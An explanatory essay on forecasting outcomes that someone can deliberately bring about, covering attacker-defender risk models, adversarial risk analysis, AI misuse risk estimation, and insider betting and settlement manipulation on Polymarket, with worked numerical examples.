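Guarding only B is right if the attacker can't investigate, or if his research can shift the probabilities only slightly. If the defender is confident that he can't test A, she should split her defences when she thinks there is more than a 62.5 per cent chance that he can test B. If she can't estimate that chance, Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence with the smallest expected loss in the worst case. That also means splitting, which sacrifices 60,000 expected lives if the attacker turns out to know nothing new.

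Brown and Cox also suggest that better-informed attackers may pose less of a threat, because an attacker who can test both plans won't attack if neither would work. In their example, this reduces the number of attacks but doesn't make the defender safer, because the attacks it prevents would have failed anyway. An attacker who can't investigate always attacks and succeeds 60 per cent of the time, while one who can test both plans attacks 72 per cent of the time and always succeeds.

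Past attacks can mislead a defender even when she has thousands of them to study. In another of Brown and Cox's invented examples, attacks of type A have succeeded 46 per cent of the time and attacks of type B only 11 per cent, so the defender strengthens her defences against A. But skilled attackers have mostly used A, and unskilled ones have mostly used B. Skilled attackers succeeded in 50 per cent of their A attacks and 91 per cent of their B attacks, while unskilled ones succeeded in 5 per cent and 10 per cent. If better defences push both groups from A to B, each group's success rate would roughly double. (The 91 per cent comes from only 11 attacks, so a real analyst should be cautious about it.) *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* (2025) similarly warns against ranking rules for fixing software flaws by how well they would have stopped past attacks, since attackers respond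 to the fixes.

These examples show that the standard method can fail, but they don't show how often it does. Its errors will be small when attackers can learn little or have few alternatives. Brown and Cox advise spending less effort on guessing where terrorists will strike and more on making systems that keep working after a strike. For an electricity grid, that means asking whether losing a substation would cause a blackout, a question that applies equally to storms and sabotage.

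### Where to spend a defence budget

The difference between chance and strategy also affects how a defender should divide her money. In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) consider cases where each extra unit of spending at a site reduces the damage there by a fixed amount. They find that the defender should concentrate on the sites where spending does the most good when she faces chance, but spread her resources to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites when she faces a strategist. Neither solution matches the common practice of funding each site in proportion to its risk.

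Suppose a disaster would do 100 units of damage in Northtown and 80 in Southtown. Each unit of spending cuts the damage by 3 if spent in Northtown or by 2 if spent in Southtown, and the budget is 20 units. A storm is equally likely to hit either town, while an attacker chooses the town where he can do more damage.

| Spending | Average damage from a storm | Damage from an attacker |
|---|---|---|
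| All 20 units in Northtown | 60 | 80 |
| 12 in Northtown, 8 in Southtown | 64 | 64 |
| In proportion to the original damage | 64.4 | 66.7 |

Spending all the money on Northtown protects best against the storm, but it leaves Southtown an easy target. If the money is divided so that an attack would do equal damage in either town, the attacker gains nothing by choosing between them. This split increases storm damage by only 4 units and reduces attack damage by 16.

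Attackers need different treatment from accidents when they choose their targets in response to the defences. An agent launched the flying bombs that fell on London in the Second World War, but Clarke's counts of the hits matched random strikes within the area he studied. A defender deciding which of those streets to protect could have treated the bombs much like a storm.

An attacker can also respond by trying harder. In the model of Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, he chooses how much effort to spend after seeing the defences. More defence makes each unit of effort less productive, which may lead him to give up or to compensate by spending more. One of their formulas for the probability of damage is

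P = a / [10(a + d + c)]

where, in this formula only, a is the attacker's effort. The defender's spending is d, and c is the security the target already has.

If c = 1 and an attacker values the damage at 250 times the cost of one unit of effort, his best choice with no extra defence is 4 units of effort, which gives him an 8 per cent chance of success. If the defender adds 5.25 units of defence, the attacker raises his effort to 6.25 units. His chance of success falls to 5 per cent, but it would have fallen to 3.9 per cent if he had not tried harder. Beyond that point, more defence reduces his effort, and at 24 units of defence he stops attacking.

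In this example, the attacker's extra effort cancels only part of the benefit of defence. An analyst who assumed the attacker's effort was fixed would overestimate the benefit of the first few units of defence spending and miss the point at which the attacker gives up. With c = 1, an attacker who values the damage at no more than 40 times the cost of a unit of effort never increases his effort.

Zhuang and Bier also find that a defender generally does at least as well by showing her defences as by hiding them, provided the attacker has a single best response. Visible defences can deter an attacker, whereas publicising a sea wall has no effect on a storm. The result assumes that both sides know each other's aims and costs, and Zhuang and Bier intend the model to give general insight rather than to guide specific decisions.

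### Modelling how the attacker decides

Game theory usually assumes that each side knows the other's preferences and beliefs, or at least that both assign the same probabilities to them. But governments rarely know a terrorist group's aims and costs, which the group has good reason to hide. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, also object that game theory tends to recommend expensive protection because it assumes an opponent who will do the most damage possible. Conventional risk analysis avoids these assumptions but leaves out the opponent's reasoning. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) presents adversarial risk analysis as a way to address the faults of both approaches.

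Adversarial risk analysis takes one side's point of view, usually the defender's. The defender is uncertain about the attacker's aims, resources and beliefs, so she assigns probabilities to the possible values of each. A computer uses these probabilities to draw one possible attacker, works out what that attacker would do, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of simulated attackers who choose an action becomes the defender's probability for that action. She then picks the defence with the best expected result.

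Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, illustrate this with invented figures for a government deciding whether to put undercover marshals on flights. Hijackers won't know whether marshals are on board. The government scores the possible results from 0 to 100:

| | No successful hijacking | Successful hijacking |
|---|---|---|
| Marshals | 80 | 0 |
| No marshals | 100 | 10 |

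Marshals cut an attempted hijacking's chance of success from 80 per cent to 10 per cent. The government thinks it faces one of two kinds of terrorist, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Hijacking was the best choice in 84 per cent of 10,000 simulations of the first kind and 39 per cent of 10,000 simulations of the second. Weighting these results by the probability of each kind gives a 75 per cent chance that terrorists will try. The expected score is then 74 with marshals and 46 without.

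With these scores, marshals are the better choice whenever the probability of an attempt exceeds 31 per cent, so the government doesn't need an accurate estimate of that probability. It should use marshals even if it were certain that the terrorists were of the second kind.

In another of Rios and Rios Insua's examples, a defender gains by modelling the attacker's beliefs. She has divided her resources equally between two sites, and each site's chance of surviving an attack equals its share of them. She thinks the attacker overestimates what she has at Site 1. He can see any resources she moves, but not how she first divided them. If she moves 15 per cent of the total to Site 2, she strengthens it while appearing to confirm that it was the weaker site. According to the model, he will then attack Site 2 with a probability of 94 per cent, and her overall chance of avoiding destruction rises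 from 50 to about 63 per cent. If she has misjudged him and he attacks Site 1, that site has only a 35 per cent chance of surviving.

The method needs three inputs: the defender's preferences, the probability of each result for every combination of defence and attack, and the probability of each attack. Banks and colleagues say the last is the hardest to obtain. They divide the defender's uncertainty into three parts. Even if she knew both sides' choices, she might not know how an attack would turn out. She may not know what the attacker wants, what he believes or what resources he has. She may also not know how he makes decisions, since he might calculate carefully, follow a habit or choose at random.

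The attacker's choice may also depend on what he expects the defender to do, which depends on what he thinks she expects of him, and so on, in theory without end. Rios and Rios Insua stop when the defender has no more information, represent what she doesn't know with a deliberately vague distribution, and check whether changing it would alter the recommendation. Banks and colleagues report that people rarely reason more than two levels deep except in highly structured games such as chess, so a few levels may be enough.

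Most of these figures have to come from intelligence reports and expert opinion, and the calculations can make guesses look more precise than they are. The marshals example also assumes that attackers maximise their expected gain. *Detecting Ambiguity Aversion in Cyberattack Behavior to Inform Cognitive Defense Strategies* (2025) argues that hackers in an unfamiliar network often have no reliable odds to calculate with, and that people choose differently when the odds are unknown. An analyst can model a different decision rule, but has to know which one to use. Rios and Rios Insua concede that realistic problems, with hundreds of possible decisions, could be too complex to compute.

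Some evidence from models suggests that the method helps. *Adversarial Graph Traversal* (2026) reports an advantage for a traveller who uses adversarial risk analysis to choose a route while an opponent tries to hinder the journey. Its example is a military convoy in a city. Testing the method against real attackers would be far harder, since attacks are rare and nobody can observe the ones that a defence deterred. Game theorists also have a partial answer to the complaint about shared knowledge. According to Zhuang and Bier, earlier work found that a defender who is unsure how much the attacker values each target hedges somewhat, but the solution doesn't change radically.

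### Natural and deliberate catastrophes

Most natural catastrophes are improbable, and the historical record limits how high their probability could be. The record may be little help in estimating the probability of deliberate catastrophes, because nobody had the means to cause them until recently. Asteroid impacts are unusual because they could happen naturally or be caused deliberately.

The astronomers Sagan and Ostro (1994), in *Long-Range Consequences Of Interplanetary Collisions*, accepted that asteroid impacts were a real risk but argued that the technology to divert asteroids was even more dangerous, because a country that can push an asteroid away from the Earth may be able to push one towards it. According to Nautilus' *Should We Really Be Messing with Asteroid Orbits*, Sagan put the chance of needing to divert an asteroid in any 50-year period at about 1 in 10,000, and reasoned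 that misuse was almost certainly more likely.

If Sagan was right, building the technology would increase the total risk, because it can prevent at most the 1 in 10,000 natural risk. But misuse could be three times as likely as a dangerous natural asteroid and still have only a 3 in 10,000 chance of happening in 50 years. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord considers a self-inflicted impact extremely unlikely but possibly a bigger risk than a natural one.

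Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* argues that such weapons are not a pressing concern. Asteroids would make awkward weapons because an attacker would need a suitable one and might have to steer it for years, during which other countries could notice and try to push it off course. A government that could steer an asteroid could probably build nuclear missiles, which arrive within an hour. Both r and s may therefore be very small, though an attacker who wanted to destroy civilisation might accept the delay.

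For human extinction, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall used our survival so far to limit the natural risk in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019). *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years. If natural causes had a constant 1 in 14,000 chance of wiping us out each year, the probability of surviving that long would be

(1 − 1/14,000)^200,000 ≈ 6 in 10 million

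so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the probability of surviving would be about 10 per cent. An obvious objection is that only survivors can do this calculation, but the paper examined that bias and found that it was unlikely to change the bound much.

The argument applies to asteroids, volcanoes and natural diseases because humans have faced them throughout those 200,000 years. It provides almost no evidence about engineered diseases, which nobody could have made for nearly all of that time.

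In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects) over the next century. He gave natural pandemics a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one and engineered pandemics a 1 in 30 chance, more than 300 times higher. These are his personal judgements, and he warned that the true risks could easily be three times higher or lower. An engineered pathogen could also escape by accident, so the comparison is not purely between chance and intent.

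Ord returned to the subject in a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*. He described changes since the book that lower the risk from pandemics, including better vaccine technology, and others that raise it, including the possibility that AI will help more people make biological weapons. He focused more on the direction of these changes than on new figures.

The two pandemic estimates rest on very different evidence. Analysts can estimate p for natural pandemics from the long history of disease. For engineered pandemics, they have to judge how many people will be able to make a suitable pathogen, how many of them would want to, and how often they would succeed. Someone who thinks almost nobody would want to cause such a catastrophe could reasonably arrive at a figure far below 1 in 30.

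### Intent in models of AI risk

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) accounts for intent by counting attackers and attempts. Its model combines the number of groups that carry out a given type of attack, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that all the necessary steps succeed, and the damage from a successful attack. The researchers first estimate these quantities for attackers who use little or no AI, then estimate how much AI would change them.

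Suppose ten groups each try a type of cyberattack five times a year, succeed 2 per cent of the time and do $10 million of damage with each success. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI doubles their success rate, the expected damage doubles to $20 million. But easier attacks may also attract more attackers. If ten more groups attack as often, with the same success rate and damage per success, the expected damage reaches $40 million. An analyst who considers only AI's effect on the success rate would miss half of that damage.

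Murray and colleagues rely largely on experts for these figures, ask for ranges instead of single numbers, and run simulations to combine them. The estimates can account for attackers' reactions, but only if the experts think of them. They also say that the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on that risk. That limit applies to the people who could have carried out an attack in those years. If AI gives more people the ability, the lack of past attacks becomes weaker evidence about future risk.

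Murray and colleagues quote a simpler formula from Wisakanto and colleagues. It multiplies the probability that a dangerous AI capability exists by the probability that someone misuses it and the probability that the misuse causes harm. This is close to threat times vulnerability, and Brown and Cox's objection applies to it too. The probability of misuse may change once a developer adds safeguards, because attackers can switch to another model or method.

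*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) finds that people evaluating AI models have begun to consider who might attack, but not yet systematically. Cybersecurity analysts usually profile attackers from what they have already done, but before releasing a new model, a developer has to consider people who have not yet done anything. Jackson and colleagues point out that existing tools for measuring cyber risk are designed around human attackers with fairly stable characteristics and don't account for an AI system that is itself the attacker.

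Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve researchers, distinguish accidents from attacks most explicitly in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They consider many financial firms whose AI agents all depend on the same underlying model, and they describe a cyber event by how it gets in, what it does, and what determines when and where it happens. An event is unintentional if its timing and target do not depend on how the firms have set up their systems, as with a faulty update, and ordinary models of shared shocks apply. It is intentional if someone chooses the timing and target after studying those systems, in which case the attacker chooses quantities that are fixed in the accident model.

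The same flaw can therefore carry very different risks in an accident and in an attack. In the accident model, a faulty update harms every firm that uses the shared model, so adding more firms does not reduce the average harm. An attacker also weighs his gains against his losses. Suppose breaking into one firm's systems brings him a net gain of 1 unit, while corrupting the shared model brings 1 unit per firm minus 50, because it is better guarded and attacking it is more likely to provoke retaliation. He will leave the shared model alone if 20 firms use it, but if 100 firms do, attacking it brings him a net gain of 50 units.

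The better protected a shared model is, the more firms must use it before it is worth attacking, but attackers weigh costs differently. A criminal may prefer many small thefts, while a hostile state that wants disruption may hardly care what an attack costs. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that a history of mostly criminal attacks, which the financial system absorbed without lasting damage, is little guide to the chance of a systemic one. A longer history of such attacks would not help much, because the criminals had no reason to attempt a systemic one.

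They also find that better detection can make matters worse in one respect, because an attacker with a fixed amount of effort may shift it from attacks that defenders can catch and reverse to ones that do permanent damage before anyone can respond. Limiting how many firms depend on one model, or removing an agent's ability to take the most dangerous actions, doesn't have this weakness. They describe the attacker's capability with AI as the most important and least settled input to their model, whose numbers are all illustrative.

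## How should a forecaster treat an outcome that someone can bring about?

Forecasters usually start from a base rate. A history of ordinary theft was a poor base rate for a hostile state's attack on the financial system, because thieves and hostile states have different aims. But base rates often work well for human behaviour. Insurers predict next year's car accidents from past claims, although every driver chooses how to drive.

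### When past frequencies are enough

Suppose a million people each have an independent 1 in 100 chance of moving house this year. The expected number of moves is 10,000, and there is a 95 per cent chance that the actual number will be within about 200 of that. The forecaster doesn't need to know why anyone moves, because so many separate decisions nearly average out.

When the forecast is about one person, there are no other people's choices to average over. The 1 in 100 figure is still a sensible starting point for a forecaster who knows nothing else, but a forecaster who learns that this person has just accepted a job abroad should abandon it. Averaging over many people also doesn't help much if they all react to the same event. If a government announces that a tax on house sales will rise in January, many of the million may move in December, so the forecast depends on one decision by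 the government.

A base rate also becomes unreliable when someone acquires a new motive or ability to change the outcome. For example, nobody profits from warming an airport thermometer until people bet on its readings. After betting starts, a century of temperature records is still a good guide to the weather, but not to how often people will tamper with the thermometer. Only data from after the betting began can help estimate that, and the period may be short. By the 3/n rule for lottery audits, 60 days without tampering rule out only a rate above about 5 per cent a day.

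Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake and count the agent twice. If a country's prime ministers have called early elections in 3 of the past 30 years, the base rate of 1 in 10 already reflects their motives and powers. Adding a separate term for the current prime minister would be wrong unless this one differs from the others. In the formula P(E) = r·s·a + (1 − r·s)·p, the value of p should come from a time or place where nobody was intervening. If there isn't one, it is better to start from the full base rate and adjust it for whatever has changed.

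### People who know what is coming

Someone with private knowledge of a decision can look much like someone who controls it. Both may bet heavily on an unlikely event shortly before it happens, but only the person in control makes the event more likely.

The best data on such bets come from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 10 cents implies a probability of about 10 per cent. Polymarket, one of the largest, records every trade on a public blockchain under a pseudonym. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) analysed all 435,672 markets that settled there between January 2021 and mid-March 2026, on which people had wagered $54.4 billion.

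The researchers looked for "longshot" bets, in which one account spent at least $2,500 within an hour at an average price of 35 cents or less. They found 66,425 of these, from 10,944 accounts. Overall, 14 per cent won, compared with 25 per cent in political markets and 52 per cent in military and defence markets. In the last twelve hours before the military markets closed, more longshot bets backed the winning outcome than the losing one.

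These percentages are win rates of bets, and they don't show how often unlikely events happen. Suppose there are 100 possible military strikes, each priced at 10 cents, and 10 happen. If one person bets on each of the 90 that don't happen and ten people bet on each of the 10 that do, then 100 of the 190 bets win. The win rate is 53 per cent, although only 10 per cent of the strikes happen and the prices are right on average.

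The concentration of bets on the right strikes still needs an explanation. If prices were accurate and bettors knew nothing beyond them, longshot bets should win no more than 35 per cent of the time in the long run. A rate of 52 per cent suggests that some bettors had better information, but it could have several causes. Prices can be wrong because the public is wrong. According to the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, many longshot bets on the 2024 US presidential election won because prices had understated Donald Trump's chances. Fast traders also bet after news of an event is public, while its market is still open and the price hasn't adjusted. And a single attack can settle dozens of markets at once, so thousands of bets may amount to far fewer independent tests.

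Some individual cases are harder to explain innocently. Eight accounts made a combined $1.8 million betting on the US strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025, according to the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, even though the operation used decoy bombers and stealth aircraft to hide its timing. In April 2026, US prosecutors unsealed an indictment accusing an Army master sergeant, Gannon Ken Van Dyke, of using classified information to profit from such bets.

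A second study, the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026), tried to separate likely insiders from other bettors. It sorted the 12,355 accounts behind 78,496 longshot bets into 7,761 "Small Fish", 3,278 high-volume "Whales", 760 partly automated "Bots" and 556 "Orcas". The group's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security* defines an Orca as an account that bets on only one or two types of market and wins at least 75 per cent of its longshot bets. The group found 152 Orcas in military markets, with combined winnings of more than $8 million.

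The Orcas' average return was 132 per cent, while Whales and Bots lost 1 or 2 per cent. That comparison is weak evidence, because the researchers chose the Orcas partly for winning. If 4,000 people each made a single bet with a 14 per cent chance of success, about 560 would have perfect records by luck. Over half of the Orcas placed their first longshot bet within two days of opening an account, which is more telling, though a casual gambler who joined for one big event might do the same.

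The order of the bets is better evidence, since the definition of an Orca doesn't guarantee it. Around major military events, Orcas consistently bet first and the Whales and Bots followed, according to the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's summary of the study. Copying would also help explain the 52 per cent, because one insider with nine imitators produces ten winning bets, only one of which reflects private knowledge.

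A forecaster can learn from a suspicious bet without knowing who placed it. Suppose a strike seems 10 per cent likely, and then a new account places a large bet on it. If such bets appear before 20 per cent of real strikes and 4 per cent of false alarms, the likelihood ratio is 5, which raises the probability to about 36 per cent. Later bets that only copy the first add no evidence. The forecaster also should not make this adjustment to a market price that has already risen because of the bet.

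Insider knowledge is also most valuable on narrow questions. In a sample of 56 markets on Israeli attacks on Yemen in September 2025, contracts on a specific day cost 10 cents on average, compared with 43 cents for periods of more than a week. Someone who knew the date could make a profit of $9,000 by spending $1,000 on the single-day contracts, but only about $1,300 by spending it on the longer ones.

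The Anti-Corruption Data Collective considers insider risk highest when a group such as an army or a central bank decides, because many people hear of the decision in advance. It rates the risk lower when one politician makes a personal choice, such as what to say in a speech, and lowest when the public decides, as in an election. The ranking changes if the concern is that someone will bring about the outcome in order to win a bet, because a speaker can choose to say any word, while a soldier who hears of a strike usually can't order one.

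### People who can change the result

On 30 October 2025, Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended a call with investors by reciting "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3". People had been betting on which words would come up, and Armstrong told listeners that he had been following the bets. A forecaster could have worked out from transcripts of earlier calls how often Coinbase executives said "staking". That base rate became irrelevant once Armstrong decided to say the word, because he could easily do so and nothing could stop him.

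Tampering with a thermometer takes more effort. Polymarket used to settle daily bets on the highest temperature in Paris with readings from a weather station at Charles de Gaulle Airport. The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets* reports that the readings jumped by 4°C and 5°C on the evenings of 6 and 15 April 2026 respectively, setting the day's high each time. On 15 April, the temperature reading reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon, fell to 16.9°C, and then rose to 21.9°C in 12 minutes. The humidity reading fell sharply at about the same time.

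Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim report in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* that one Polymarket user won $14,000 by betting on 22°C on the first day, and a user won $20,000 in the same way on the second. The two contracts attracted about $1.4 million in bets, and each had more than double the usual volume for Paris that month.

Amateur meteorologists noticed the first spike. MyToken's *Prediction Markets' Manipulation Problem Deepens as France Probes Weather Rigging* recounts that Sébastien Brana, who runs their forum, first suspected a faulty sensor but changed his mind after a second spike. Some forum members speculated that someone had used a battery-powered hairdryer. Météo-France, the national weather service, inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police alleging tampering with a data system.

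The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026) by ANJ, the French gambling regulator. In July, ANJ still said only that someone "may have" hacked the sensors. On 16 July, it ordered internet providers to block Polymarket's website for promoting illegal gambling, and noted that the case had revealed the lack of identity checks on users. Polymarket (2026) challenged the order in August, pointing out that it had barred trading from France since 2024. Polymarket had moved the Paris bets to a different airport's station on 19 April, but MyToken reports that it neither cancelled the two contracts nor refunded the losers.

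If someone did heat the sensor, that didn't change the weather in Paris. A forecaster needed to consider tampering only when predicting which bet would pay, not whether it would be warm. Bettors may also try to change the news report that settles a contract. The Straits Times mentions an Israeli journalist who said that Polymarket users had pressured him to alter a story about missile strikes outside Jerusalem.

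Two odd evenings in Paris are too few to measure how much betting changes an outcome, but a contract on the price of Bitcoin provides far more data. From 12 February 2026, Polymarket let people bet on whether Bitcoin would be higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. The contract settled on a price averaged across several exchanges at a single moment. Someone who had bet on "up" could therefore buy Bitcoin in the last few seconds to try to push the price above where it started.

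In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) compared trading on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, before and after the contract's launch. They found that net buying or selling in the last ten seconds of each window rose by about 50 per cent. In the roughly 6 per cent of windows in which the bet was almost even just before the close, the increase was 3.9 times as large as in the rest. About a quarter of the price movement in these windows reversed within ten seconds, whereas a price change caused by real news should have lasted.

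They then selected the tenth of windows with the most unusual late trading, about 1,600. A side with a 90 to 100 per cent chance of winning just before the close normally lost 1 per cent of the time, but it lost 34 per cent of the time when a late push in one of the selected windows went against it.

This alone doesn't prove that anyone cheated. Any large trade can move the price, whatever the trader's reason, so selecting windows with heavy late trading also selects windows in which the leader was at risk of losing. Dai and colleagues considered whether the trades came from market makers protecting themselves against losses on contracts they had sold. They argue that such traders would have built up their positions gradually and had little to protect once a contract was nearly decided.

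They also identified 821 accounts, out of about 243,000, as likely manipulators. Over two months, these accounts made $8.2 million in the suspicious windows and broke even in the others, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in the suspicious windows. They relied on profits to identify the accounts because a blockchain doesn't show traders' intentions.

In August 2026, Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price, which soon covered the last 60 seconds. A push in the last ten seconds then moved the settlement price only a sixth as far. The late surges largely disappeared, and the remaining ones no longer changed who won. By the same method, the researchers identified 921 accounts that made $7.4 million in suspicious windows in the 79 days before the change, but only $8,000 in the 79 days after it. Some of that drop would have happened anyway, because accounts chosen for their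 profits include some that were lucky and wouldn't have kept earning as much. But luck can't explain why the surges in trading appeared with the contract and faded when the rule changed.

Even frequent manipulation may leave an upset unlikely. If 5 per cent of nearly decided windows contain a push against the leader, the leader loses 34 per cent of those windows and 1 per cent of the others, or about 2.7 per cent overall. That is almost three times the normal rate, but the leader still wins more than 97 per cent of the time.

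### Forecasts that change what they predict

In Paris, the bets gave someone a reason to interfere. A forecast can also change an event when nobody has bet on it, as when attackers read a defender's risk assessment. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In one of their examples, a bank considers a borrower likely to default and therefore charges more interest, which makes a default more likely.

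Suppose a radio station publishes the probability x that a road will be jammed, and some drivers avoid the road when x is high. If the actual probability of a jam is 0.8 − 0.6x, a forecast of 80 per cent keeps enough drivers away to cut it to 32 per cent. The only accurate forecast is the one that remains true after people have heard it:

x = 0.8 − 0.6x, so x = 0.5

In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that at least one forecast will stay correct after the public reacts to it, as long as the reaction doesn't jump suddenly as the forecast changes. A forecaster who doesn't know exactly how the public will react may still find this forecast by trial and error. For example, if a station starts by forecasting an 80 per cent chance of a traffic jam and keeps replacing its forecast with the frequency of jams that the last one produced,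 the forecast goes from 80 to 32 to 61 to 44 per cent and gradually settles at 50. If drivers reacted so strongly that each extra point in the forecast cut the probability of a jam by more than a point, the corrections would overshoot and never settle.

Perdomo and colleagues prove a similar result for computer models repeatedly retrained on new data. Retraining settles on a stable model if ε is less than γ/β, where ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ is the minimum curvature of the penalty for errors, and β is a limit on how quickly the slope of that penalty can change. In their simulations of loan applicants who adjusted their applications to suit a credit-scoring model, retraining converged when the applicants reacted weakly but not when they reacted strongly.

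A stable forecast can still cause harm. Suppose a bank has a 2 per cent chance of collapse if the published forecast is below 10 per cent, but a 99 per cent chance if the forecast is above 50 per cent, because depositors panic. A published forecast of either 2 or 99 per cent would then be accurate. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast and the result (1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. The expected score is 0.0196 for the 2 per cent forecast and 0.0099 for the 99 per cent forecast, so a forecaster who cared only about the score would publish the 99 per cent forecast, which makes a collapse likely.

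Market prices are published forecasts too. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective warns that if traders can spot an insider's bet on a military strike within minutes, foreign armies and intelligence agencies can too. A target that sees the price jump might move its equipment or strike first, and an attacker that has lost surprise might call off the operation. The insider's bet would then have made the strike less likely.

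### The case for ignoring manipulation

Most outcomes that people bet on are probably not worth manipulating. Suppose someone buys K contracts at an average price of c dollars, then spends C dollars on an attempt that gives the event a probability s of happening. The expected profit is

K(s − c) − C

With 20,000 contracts at 5 cents each and an even chance of success, an attempt is profitable on average if bringing about the outcome costs less than $9,000. If only 2,000 contracts are for sale at that price, the limit falls to $900. The risk of punishment adds to the cost. A 10 per cent chance of a penalty that the manipulator considers as bad as losing $100,000 adds $10,000, which makes both attempts unprofitable. These limits may not deter a chief executive who can say a word for free, or someone who wants the outcome for other reasons.

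Manipulation can also become less effective as it becomes more frequent. In Dai and colleagues' model, traders on the Bitcoin exchange pay less attention to late orders when they expect more of them to come from manipulators, so each manipulation moves the price less. The manipulator earns most by intervening only some of the time, which keeps r below one.

Longer contracts seem much safer. Polymarket's fifteen-minute Bitcoin contract settled by the same rule as the five-minute one, but late trading rose by only about 7 per cent and had no detectable effect on the price.

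Dai and colleagues also cite reassuring earlier research. In laboratory markets, other traders anticipated the manipulators' orders and discounted them, so prices remained accurate. In field studies, the effects of attempted manipulation soon faded. One theoretical paper found that manipulators can even improve a market's accuracy by making it more profitable for informed traders to bet against them.

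That research mostly concerns people who push a market's price away from the true probability without changing the event. Other traders can expect to profit by correcting the price. If the manipulator changes the event, or the reading that settles the contract, traders who bet on the original probability lose, so they have no reason to correct the price. The market may then accurately predict a rigged result.

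Someone else then has to notice the manipulation and stop it, which can take time. In Paris, amateurs spotted the first spike quickly, but a second followed nine days later, and the winning bets stood. The five-minute Bitcoin contract ran under its original rule for nearly six months. Polymarket announced the rule change two weeks after Bloomberg reported on the first version of the study by Dai and colleagues. As with rigged lotteries, the known cases leave out any manipulation that nobody noticed.

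The counterargument is therefore strong for elections and other outcomes that are hard to change, and weak for outcomes that one person can easily change before anyone can react. A forecaster has to decide which kind they are dealing with.

### A forecast from start to finish

Suppose a prediction market takes bets on whether an airport's official sensor will report a high of at least 22°C today. The weather service forecasts a high of 18°C. The figures below are invented, but the situation resembles the one in Paris.

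The forecaster first checks what settles the bet, which is the sensor's reading after the airport has discarded any readings it considers faulty. Predicting the outcome of the bet is therefore slightly different from predicting the weather.

The forecaster next estimates the chance rate from the 1,000 days with similar forecasts before betting began. The reported high exceeded the forecast by 4°C or more on five of those days, so p = 0.005. This rate includes accidental sensor faults as well as warm afternoons.

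Airport staff could tamper with the sensor, as could anyone able to reach it from a nearby road. Their motive would be the betting, so only the period since it started is useful for estimating r. People have bet on 40 similar sensors for 100 days each, and investigators have found four attempts at tampering, successful or not, in those 4,000 sensor-days. If half of all attempts go unnoticed, the true rate is 1 in 500 sensor-days. Today, betting on temperatures well above the forecast is unusually heavy. The forecaster believes such heavy betting is five times as common on days when someone tampers as on other days, which raises r to about 0.01.

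A tamperer might prefer a target of 20°C or 21°C, which would be easier to reach and less conspicuous. The forecaster assigns half of the probability to 22°C or more, so a = 0.5.

The forecaster estimates that someone who tries to heat the sensor will succeed 80 per cent of the time. But the airport compares the readings with those of a second sensor and catches three out of four false readings. This opposition cuts s from 0.8 to 0.2. If the second sensor is visible from the road, it may also deter people from trying, which would lower r.

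| | Morning | Evening, with a high of 18°C so far |
|---|---|---|
| Chance rate (p) | 0.005 | 0.0001 |
| Arranged (r·s·a) | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Not arranged ((1 − r·s)·p) | 0.00499 | 0.0001 |
| Combined estimate | 0.6 per cent | 0.11 per cent |

In the morning, the possibility of tampering raises the estimate only from 0.5 to 0.6 per cent, a difference smaller than the likely error in the weather forecast. By evening, the air is cooling and is very unlikely to reach 22°C naturally. If tamperers tend to wait until then, as someone may have done in Paris, a reading of 22°C is 11 times as likely as it would be without tampering, but its probability is still only about 1 in 900. If the reading does jump to 22°C, the odds are about 10 to 1 that someone arranged it.

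The forecaster is least certain about r. Suppose they think it could equally well be 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1. Because the formula is linear in r, the right value is the average, 0.037, not the middle value, 0.01. Using the average raises the evening estimate to 0.38 per cent, or about 1 in 260. A small chance that tampering is common can therefore contribute more to a forecast than the forecaster's best guess.

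### Checking the forecast afterwards

A forecaster can't tell from one evening whether a forecast of 0.11 per cent was right. The sensor will almost certainly read 18°C, and that result would fit a forecast of 0.01 per cent nearly as well. To test the method, the forecaster has to apply it to many sensors and compare its forecasts with those based on the chance rate alone.

It makes sense to test the two methods where they disagree most. Distinguishing the morning estimates of 0.5 and 0.6 per cent would take more than 20,000 days of readings. In 5,000 comparable evenings, which 40 sensors provide in about four months, the chance rate implies 0.5 late jumps to 22°C and the combined estimate implies 5.5. The probability of seeing three or more is about 1 per cent if the chance rate is right and 91 per cent if the combined estimate is right. These figures assume that the jumps are independent,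 so a single gang that tampers with several sensors would make the test less reliable.

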